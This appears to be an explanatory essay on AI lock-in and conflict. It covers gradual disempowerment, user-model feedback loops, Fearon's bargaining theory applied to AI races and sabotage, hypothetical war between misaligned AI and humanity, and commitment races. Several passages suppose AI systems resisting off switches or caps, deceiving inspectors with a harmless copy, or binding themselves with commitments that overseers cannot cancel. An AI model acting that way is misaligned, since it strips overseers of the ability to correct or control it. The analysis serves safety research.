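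One objection to permanent lock-in is that earlier dynasties also used their power to secure more power, and they all eventually fell or gave it up. They could not keep reducing the risk of invasion, revolt or a bad succession indefinitely. AI might allow a regime to do this, but the regime would first have to survive until it had capable enough AI, which could take longer than its control would last.

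Destroying an alternative permanently is often easier than preserving a regime. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. A short-lived regime with early AI could also destroy people or traditions, and its later collapse would not bring them back.

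### Disempowerment without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if nobody set out to take it from them. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep the security forces on his side.

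If AI could do people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have strong reasons to use it, and those that refused might lose out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to the situation in states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. As people became less useful, those in power would have less reason to listen to them.

Trying to solve one problem caused by AI could make another worse. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and used the money to support everyone who had lost their job. This would keep people fed, but they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. AI companies could also use some of their profits to lobby for weaker regulation and influence public opinion.

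Some early signs might look like good news. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. They recommend also tracking other measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, finds this kind of scenario unlikely because it leaves out most of the opposition to AI. He says all the scenario's feedback loops make the problem worse, whereas people would form movements against AI and change how their societies used it. They might do this early, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make depositors withdraw their money.

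This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, but they argue that pressures in one system would weaken resistance in the others. The two sides disagree about which forces would be stronger, and neither has measured them. Jedlička's view is not very reassuring either. He thinks gradual scenarios underestimate the risk of major social conflict, so people might avoid a slow loss of control only by fighting over it.

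### Feedback between users and models

Culture might also become less open to change because people learn from AI systems that have learned from people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

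*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this kind of loop could entrench false beliefs. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate a quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI their current belief, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs.

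Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Every time opinions go from the people to the AI and back, the recycled confidence is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is at most 1, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled opinions and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the number is 4, so five round trips multiply the original confidence by about 1,000.

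With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Whether lock-in is almost inevitable in a large population depends on how the weights change as the group grows. If the AI averaged people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the number above would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger, and that fact-checking could work against the loop.

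They also ran simulations with 100 AI agents, which started with opinions taken from Reddit on four controversial topics. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised what the whole group thought. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale or the other. But the agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and received no new evidence from outside the group, so the simulations are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in people.

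Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over one year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Their main test used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. They scored the diversity of these concepts on a scale from 0, if all were identical, to 1, if all were unrelated.

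They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Most other influences on what people discuss should change smoothly, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. But over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

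Qiu and colleagues also studied the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for who they were and for several other factors. New model versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main result was not (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. People may have started using the site for different tasks without changing their beliefs. The study gives some support to the idea that model updates narrow what users talk about, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs became difficult to reverse.

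### How fast, how visible and how late

These routes would leave different amounts of time to respond. Nobody has measured these times, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Route | Likely speed | Visibility | Latest point at which people could probably reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI-based institution | Years or decades after AGI | High, since it needs dominance or broad agreement | Before loyal AI controls the military and police |
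| Seizure of power by a small group | Days to months, after longer preparation | Low if the AI's loyalties are secret, until the coup begins | While enough soldiers and officials can still refuse to cooperate |
| Lock-in escape velocity | A few years at first, then decades | High, but each extension may look temporary | Before the regime can renew its power without human support, perhaps during its first period |
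| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | The changes are visible, but people may disagree about what they mean | While companies and states still need people's work, taxes or consent |
| Feedback between users and models | Months for small effects, probably years for entrenched beliefs | Low without access to data on how people use AI | While people still have independent evidence and are willing to consider it |

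A secret plan to seize power probably leaves overseers the least time to respond. If the first detectable sign is the coup itself, they may have only a few days, and the systems they would use to respond may be loyal to somebody else. They would have to act beforehand, by checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and making sure no small group had sole control of the most capable ones.

Gradual disempowerment would give people much longer to respond, but their ability to do so might decline over that time. Governments could spend years disputing whether rising AI use was harmful, while voters and workers lost some of the influence they would need to change course. A general strike, for example, would put little pressure on companies that no longer needed their workers.

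## Why capable AI systems might fight when a settlement would suit them all

A regime that entrenches itself gets something it wants, but a war can leave every side worse off than a deal they could have made beforehand. It is therefore less obvious why capable, calculating parties would start one. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) use the term "costly conflict" for a conflict where everyone involved would have preferred some other possible outcome. To explain how AI systems could end up in such a conflict, they draw on a theory that political scientists developed for states.

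### What a war wastes

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard statement of the puzzle. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.7 probability of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the war itself. A can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than war, and this range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20 in total.

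Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would make A and B lose the equivalent of cA and cB as shares of the prize. Both would then rather accept any split that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB than fight. The stronger side still gets more, and neither needs goodwill towards the other.

Fearon used this result to reject some familiar explanations of war. The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but it does not explain why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. Even if both sides expect to gain from a war, they would gain more from the right deal. A proper explanation has to identify what stops them from finding that deal or keeping to it.

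The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. A throne, for example, is hard to share, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute about which prince would take the Spanish one. But Fearon points out that rivals can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, because a lottery would divide the prize fairly enough if each side could trust the other to accept losing.

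### Private information

A and B may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its chance at 0.6. A then wants at least 60 and B wants at least 50, which adds up to more than the prize. If both were fully rational and had the same evidence, they would agree on the odds, so the disagreement has to come from something that only one of them knows. Neither can simply take the other's word for it, because each would get a better deal by exaggerating its chances.

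Even when A and B agree about the odds of winning, A may not know how much fighting would harm B. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 5 or 25, only B knows which, and A makes one final demand. B will accept a demand for 75 in either case, but a demand for 95 only if the harm is 25. Demanding 95 therefore gives A an even chance of getting 95 or a war worth 60 to it, for an average of 77.5. That is more than the certain 75 from the lower demand, so it is rational for A to demand 95 and risk war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that the harm would be low, because it would announce the same thing if the harm were high. Fearon proved that in a more general version of this game, such announcements do not change the risk of war.

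He thinks something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese intelligence clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region, while the Tsar and his advisers thought Japan would not dare to attack, and they refused to make real concessions. The Japanese government could hardly have corrected them, because Russian leaders had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

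### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two parties can know everything relevant about each other and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a deal, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help much either, because a gunslinger who mistakenly trusts the other even once may be killed.

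States face this problem when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins with a probability of 0.85 if it attacks first, but only 0.6 if B does. With the same prize and costs as before, A can expect 75 from a surprise attack and B can expect 30, so no division of the 100 would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that this problem has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 put a very high value on striking first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same military technology. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

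In a preventive war, a side that expects to become relatively weaker attacks while it still has the advantage. Such wars seem to have been more common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor even claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one.

Suppose the prize now yields 1 in every period, and each side values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff today. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, and the winner would keep the prize forever. If war reduces B's payoff by 1, fighting today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B.

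A is getting stronger, and from the next period on, B's chance of winning will be only q. A will then offer B no more than B could expect from fighting, which is 10q − 1. The most A can do for B today is to hand over this period's whole yield. So peace is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10q − 1) = 0.1 + 9q.

This is less than 6 if q is below about 0.66, so a fall of less than five percentage points in B's chance of winning is enough to make it attack now.

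Both would do better with a permanent deal. If B received 0.65 in every period, the deal would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, and A can expect only 2 from fighting today. But if q were going to fall to 0.5, B would know that A could later cut B's share to 0.4. Fearon stresses that B has enough reason to fight now if it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

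Making war more damaging does very little at first to solve the problem, because A can also take advantage of B's reluctance to fight later on.

| Cost of war to B | Value to B of fighting today | B attacks if its chance next period is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| More than 6 | Less than 1 | B never attacks |

Once war costs B more than 6, A can always keep the peace by giving B today's yield, however weak B is about to become.

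The speed of a power shift matters at least as much as the cost of war. With a war cost of 1, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.5 in a single period. If the same fall comes in five steps of 0.04, A can compensate B at every step and they stay at peace. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein cites later work by Fearon for the general point that rational parties may be able to bargain while power shifts continuously. A fast takeoff would therefore be more dangerous than a slow one even if both ended with the same balance of power.

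Real wars rarely have a single cause. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be much stronger, and Russia could not credibly have promised to use that strength with restraint in the Balkans. But they also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but probably would not have caused one by itself.

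### Miscoordination and spite

The theory so far explains conflict between parties who want the prize but would rather not fight for it. Clifton and colleagues add two further causes. One is that parties may fail to agree on a deal when several would be acceptable to them all. In the first example, A might insist on 75 while B insists on 35, although both would prefer any split between those demands to a war. The danger is greatest if each has already committed to its demand.

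Some AI systems might also have preferences that make conflict less bad for them, and spite is the clearest example. Suppose each side loses s units of satisfaction for every unit the other gains. Peacefully splitting 100 then gives the two sides a combined satisfaction of 100 × (1 − s), however they divide it, while war gives them 80 × (1 − s). If s is 0.5, the range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from 20 to about 7. If s is 1, no such split remains, because each side enjoys the other's losses as much as it minds its own. If s is above 1, at least one side would rather fight than accept any given division.

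Better information and more reliable promises would not stop two such systems from fighting. Preventing this cause of conflict would mean influencing AI systems' preferences, perhaps through the environments in which developers train them. Spite is less dangerous when only one side has it. If A has an s of 1 and B has an s of 0, both still prefer any split that gives A between 70 and 80 to fighting.

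### A rival's lead in AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and concludes that the inability to make binding promises is the more important source of danger. A state about to win could promise to use its AI only for peaceful purposes, but its rivals could not hold it to that promise.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals will act before they know how a state's AI development will turn out. A large enough lead might let that state develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, and losing control of its AI would also endanger everyone else. They note that people have considered extreme measures before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme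 in the early 1960s.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that governments will sabotage a threatening AI project before it is finished, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Governments might start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes would come only after that, and threats to targets unrelated to AI would come last. Governments that know their rivals can do this have less reason to attempt a sudden leap in AI.

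In the preventive-war example, sabotage gives B a way to keep its chance of winning above 0.66 without a war. People have long disputed whether sabotage would work in practice.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that governments cannot monitor the proposed red line, the point at which AI systems take over AI research completely, because progress towards it is gradual and improvements that help a model write ordinary software also help it do AI research. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a threat to punish something is not much use until one can detect it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

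Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers can restore a saved version of a damaged model, and even the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope its project survives.

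Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals' projects and stealing their best models. They also say red lines don't have to be precise, since American generals have never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that victims may not know whom to blame or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the proposal depends on neither attribution nor retaliation, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back, whoever might be responsible.

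Sabotage only delays a project, but if the delay broke up one sudden shift of power into several smaller ones, governments would have more chances to renegotiate. Poor visibility is a harder problem. Governments that cannot see how close a rival is must guess, and the less time they expect to have, the more tempted they will be to act early. Some critics think automated research could produce a decisive lead within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, which they consider plenty of time to intervene.

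RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not the rival does the same, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. These results depend on the payoffs the modeller chose. They show that two rational governments could end up sabotaging each other, but not how likely that is.

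### Nuclear weapons and the cost of acting

Fearon himself is sceptical that AGI would lead to war between major powers. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not remove their vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once, using a plan that nobody could test realistically. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead.

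If he is right, a preventive war between nuclear powers belongs in the last row of the table, because it would do so much damage that even a government in steep decline would rather make concessions. Sabotage and limited strikes would remain possible because they do much less damage, but a limited strike could still escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Leaders who really believed this would consider defeat worse than any war, so even the heaviest losses in the table would not deter them.

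Another contributor to the same collection, Karl Mueller, argues that peace depends on what leaders believe about the technology as well as on what it can do. A government that expects a disarming first strike within months might attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what would make such mistakes less likely. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it encourages developers to neglect safety. The preventive-war example gives some support to both views. More openness would make misjudging q less likely, but speed would make q fall further before anyone could renegotiate.

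Other proposals try to make falling behind less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame much of the danger on the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States become resilient enough to withstand attacks without giving up its own technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. If B is confident that its position will stay strong enough even if A makes the breakthrough first, it no longer has a reason to attack today. Resilience takes preparation, however, and a government that discovers a rival's breakthrough at the last minute will not have time to build it.

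### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies the same theory to conflicts in which one party is AI. He assumes that the systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. They would not necessarily need a government of their own, since most wars today are civil wars, which loosely organised groups can fight. He leaves out systems far more powerful than people because they would have little reason to bargain, so his analysis fits early advanced AI better than mature superintelligence.

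Goldstein expects both people and AI systems to have trouble estimating who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might be useless against software, and people have little experience of fighting over access to information or control of the internet. This uncertainty need not cause a war if both sides are uncertain in the same way, but Goldstein thinks they often would not be, because people and AI systems may analyse evidence very differently. He also worries that many people would assume AI could only ever be an obedient servant, and would see no reason to bargain with it.

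Power would also keep shifting as developers built more capable systems, and some of the most obvious compromises would shift it further. If AI systems agreed to let people switch them off, they would be weaker in every later negotiation, while if people let them improve themselves a little, they would be stronger. Fearon describes a similar problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. The Finns refused to give up some tiny islands partly because they thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war both wanted to avoid.

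A war might be unusually hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies have often respected obvious boundaries without any formal agreement, as when China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for an enemy to spare in return. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks its enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and without a familiar boundary it may have no basis for that confidence.

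Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, designing systems that reason more like people, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic politics. A cap on growth would have to come early, because a system powerful enough to bargain over the cap would have the same reason to resist it as to resist an off switch. His argument applies only if AI systems are seriously misaligned. It gives no reason to expect people to go to war with intent-aligned systems, although these could still fight each other on behalf of rival governments.

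### Why the first systems may be worse at avoiding war

One objection is that systems capable enough to start a catastrophic war should also be able to avoid one. AI may eventually be much better than people at revealing what it knows and keeping agreements. An AI system could give a rival a copy of itself to examine, which a person cannot do. Two systems could also jointly build a successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty.

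*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, studies agents that can read each other's programs and make their disclosures conditional on what the other agent will do. In 1904, Japan could not safely reveal its plans because Russia would have used them. An agent in Japan's position that could verify its rival's program might reveal such a secret, but only if the rival was bound not to exploit it.

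Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more modest use of AI, as an inspector. It could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the centre was building a forbidden kind of system, whereas a human inspector might remember and leak other secrets. Such a tool would be valuable because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection as Fearon. Ordinary inspections would therefore have to reveal many military and commercial secrets to be useful.

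Clifton and colleagues accept that mature AI might solve many of these problems, but give two reasons why early systems might not. One is that the abilities may arrive in an unhelpful order. A system might be able to disable a power grid or direct a military campaign well before it could inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. Until then, it might be little better than people at making credible promises. In 2026, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, whereas a year earlier Hendrycks and colleagues had described AI inspectors as speculative, though increasingly plausible. This is consistent with harmful abilities arriving first, but breaking into a company's systems is very different from starting a war, and nobody has measured how long the gap between the two kinds of ability would last.

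A rival that inspects a copy of a system also needs evidence that the copy is genuine. The system could deceive its rival by handing over a harmless version of itself while keeping a different one in charge of its weapons. The rival might therefore need to inspect the hardware as well as the program, which again risks exposing military secrets.

Competition could also lead developers to lock in designs that rivals cannot inspect. Suppose a transparent system takes six months longer to build than an opaque one, and each government fears that the delay would leave it vulnerable to its rival. Both build the opaque system, even if each would prefer that both build the transparent one. Replacing it later would be difficult because a government that took its military AI out of service to rebuild it would be weaker in the meantime, and its rival could not credibly promise to leave it alone while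 the rival's own AI remained opaque.

This form of lock-in need not be permanent. Researchers might learn to interpret the opaque systems, or the two governments might replace them a few at a time, so that neither was ever very vulnerable. But a war during the transition could do lasting damage. Overseers would have from the first sign that rivals were choosing opaque designs until the rivals depended on those designs too heavily to switch. This could take years, and the early signs would be fairly visible, so overseers would have a much better chance of responding in time than in a sudden crisis.

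Even if early AI systems are no better than people at avoiding war, they may still often avoid it, as people do. Most disputes between states never become violent, and criminal gangs and competing companies often divide a market instead of destroying each other. Peace can also develop without shared goals. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents when the monkeys are around. Misaligned AI systems might likewise find people useful, or find it easier to avoid people than to fight them.

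These examples are good evidence that opposed goals do not inevitably lead to war. They are weaker evidence about a period of rapid change, because the relative strength of wolves and monkeys does not shift within a few months. The overall risk of war can also be high even if few disputes lead to war. If each serious dispute between AI systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in war, independently of the others, 700 disputes would carry about a 50% chance of at least one war.

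## Commitments made too early

Two sides that have bound themselves to incompatible demands will fight even if both would rather settle. They could usually avoid this by waiting to see what the other side wants, but Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI systems might have a strong reason not to wait.

One of Kokotajlo's examples is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. This works on anyone who responds to the current situation and ignores how it came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents consequentialists and says they are both bullies and cowards, since they make threats that will probably work and give in to threats they believe. When two such agents meet, each has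 reason to commit first, and if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

Reputation usually limits this behaviour. Even a purely calculating child may refuse to hand over lunch money, because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks reputation may matter too little when the stakes are very high. He called his claims "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was big, but in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

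### Two ideas of fairness

Commitments can also lead to disaster when nobody means to be aggressive. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think for a while about bargaining, and each commits to punish heavily anyone who bullies it. Many years later they meet and find that they disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they end up in an all-out war.

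The Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are both standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose systems A and B have 100 units of electricity to divide and get nothing if they disagree. A could use all 100, but B could use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because no other split has a product as large as 2,500. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could have gained twice as much as B. If each system uses the definition that favours it, A claims 67 units and B claims 50. That is about 17 more than they have to divide, and both have promised to fight over the difference.

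Intent alignment would not prevent this, since both systems might be faithfully protecting the people they work for. Kokotajlo suggests that people could come to wish they had built an AI that cared only about paperclips.

### Why "first" need not mean first by the clock

A commitment has no influence on a rival that does not know about it. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Friday without having heard of A, B has conceded nothing by committing later. But if A can study B's design on Monday and predict that B will commit on Friday, A may have to give way before B has done anything. According to Kokotajlo, the outcome depends on what each agent has learned about the other's commitments by the time it chooses.

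Not knowing about a rival's commitment can be an advantage. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel can't pressure an opponent who is blindfolded. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI systems that can block themselves from learning about each other's commitments. A system might do this while it develops a better strategy, to show its rival that an early demand would have no effect. But the rival might do the same, and then neither would see a clash coming.

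### How often claims would clash

In his research agenda, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both might lock in the demand before either detects that the two demands are incompatible.

Suppose each side must claim either 60 or 40 out of 100 without seeing the other's claim. Each gets what it claims unless both claim 60, which leads to conflict and leaves both with 0. If both claim 40, neither side gets the remaining 20. Let q be the probability that the other side claims 40. Claiming 60 is worth 60q on average, while claiming 40 is always worth 40, so claiming 60 is better if q is above 2/3.

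In the symmetric equilibrium, both sides follow the same strategy and neither could do better by changing it. Each claims 60 with a probability of 1/3, so both do so one time in nine. If the payoff from conflict is −100 instead, claiming 60 has an expected payoff of 60q − 100(1 − q), where q is the probability that the other side does not claim 60. This exceeds 40 only if q is above 7/8. In equilibrium, each side then claims 60 with a probability of 1/8, so both do so one time in 64.

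| Payoff to each side from conflict | Claim 60 if the other's chance of claiming 40 is above | How often both claim 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 1 time in 4 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 time in 9 |
| −100 | 7/8 | 1 time in 64 |

The average payoff is 40 in every row because, in equilibrium, the risky claim has the same expected payoff as the safe one. Making conflict milder does not help the two sides on average, because they then fight more often.

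All this assumes that each side correctly judges how the other will behave. If both thought the other was 90 per cent likely to claim 40, both would claim 60, and conflict would be certain even in the last row. DiGiovanni deliberately does not assume that AI systems will have accurate beliefs about each other or reach an equilibrium. This seems right for a commitment race, because the systems choose before they have had time to learn much about each other.

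The system that commits first gets 60 instead of 40. In the last row, a system that expected to get only 40 by waiting would do better to claim 60 at once if the chance of a clash was below 1 in 8.

### A lock-in that causes a conflict

A commitment is a kind of lock-in because it greatly narrows what a system might later do. It does not require the dominance or surveillance that a permanent regime would need. To make one, an AI system might only have to change its own code or give binding instructions to a successor, which could take almost no time. The resulting conflict might not begin until years later.

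If overseers notice the commitments only when the two systems meet, it is too late to undo them. They might find a record earlier, but that wouldn't help if the commitments were already binding. Overseers could keep the power to cancel any commitment, but a rival that knew this would have less reason to give way. A government that wanted its AI to bargain hard might therefore remove this safeguard deliberately.

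Early commitments are less dangerous while developers can still retrain an AI system or restore an earlier version. If they know the system has committed to fight and are willing to intervene, they can remove the commitment before the fighting starts.

### Whether capable systems would see the trap

Kokotajlo argues that the race pressures an AI system to commit before it has done the necessary thinking. This is his reply to the objection that a system clever enough to bind itself should also be clever enough to foresee the crash. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both gain if they let the pot grow, but each does best by taking the larger share just before the other would. Similarly, AI systems would benefit collectively from learning more before committing, but each benefits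 individually from committing early.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an AI system that fell for this argument would fall for many other silly reasons to act at once, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection is not very comforting, because the argument for committing early is not obviously silly. In the claims example, a side that commits first and makes sure the other knows does get more.

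People rarely ruin themselves with threats like these, but there are good reasons not to rely on that record to predict how AI systems would behave. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Nothing terrible happened, because she could not bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself just by altering its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and might not believe that other powerful agents would exploit a reputation for weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no authority to stop them. These reasons do not show how often AI systems would behave worse than people.

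A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) need not hurry to make commitments. It mainly concerns ASIs so far apart that they can influence each other only by predicting each other's behavior. According to the post, a system only has to commit before it looks at its rival's commitment, and it can put off looking for as long as it likes. Both systems can therefore think carefully, commit to something moderate, and only then look.

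The post also suggests that systems could scale their punishments to the size of their disagreement. Suppose two systems each want 51 per cent of a pie and are willing to leave the other 49. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. If each takes 50, the punishments leave them both with 47, so a small disagreement does only a little damage. Two systems that each wanted 60 would end up with 20 each, and two that each wanted two thirds would end up with nothing. The rule therefore works best when the claims are already nearly compatible.

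Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A system that normally refuses ultimatums might make an exception for any rival that bound itself before it could know about the exception. The exception would seem harmless, because it could not encourage such a rival to issue an ultimatum. But if careful systems reasoned this way, hasty ones would win after all, and the race to commit first could begin again. The author still thinks graded punishment might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

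Even without this flaw, the argument would be weakest for early advanced AI. Superintelligences on opposite sides of the universe may be able to avoid looking at each other, but this would be much harder for two governments' systems in a dispute over a border or a shipping lane, and events could impose deadlines on both.

### A delay before commitments bind

One remedy is to make all commitments provisional at first. Suppose AI systems register their commitments with an international body, and none takes effect for 24 hours. System A claims 60 at noon, and system B, which has not seen that claim, also claims 60 a minute later. They have a day to notice the clash. Under the body's rules, B can file a decision to withdraw if A's claim stands, but A, which registered earlier, cannot make its decision depend on B's. B would therefore have good reason to settle for 40. The body would have to keep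 these decisions secret until the delay ended, because otherwise each side would race to announce that it would never withdraw.

If overseers watched the register, the delay would also give them at least 24 hours to respond. In the river example, overseers had 30 hours to respond before the two commitments took effect.

A system could still bind itself outside the register, so the register would work only if most powerful parties used it and penalised outside commitments. It would also do nothing about a system that secretly changed its own values. B might refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A still gets more by registering first, so the race would continue, though with less chance of a crash.

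A system might instead make its commitment conditional, demanding 60 unless it found that its rival had made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that if the rival knew this, it could exploit the system by demanding more. Each system might therefore still prefer an unconditional demand.

### Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

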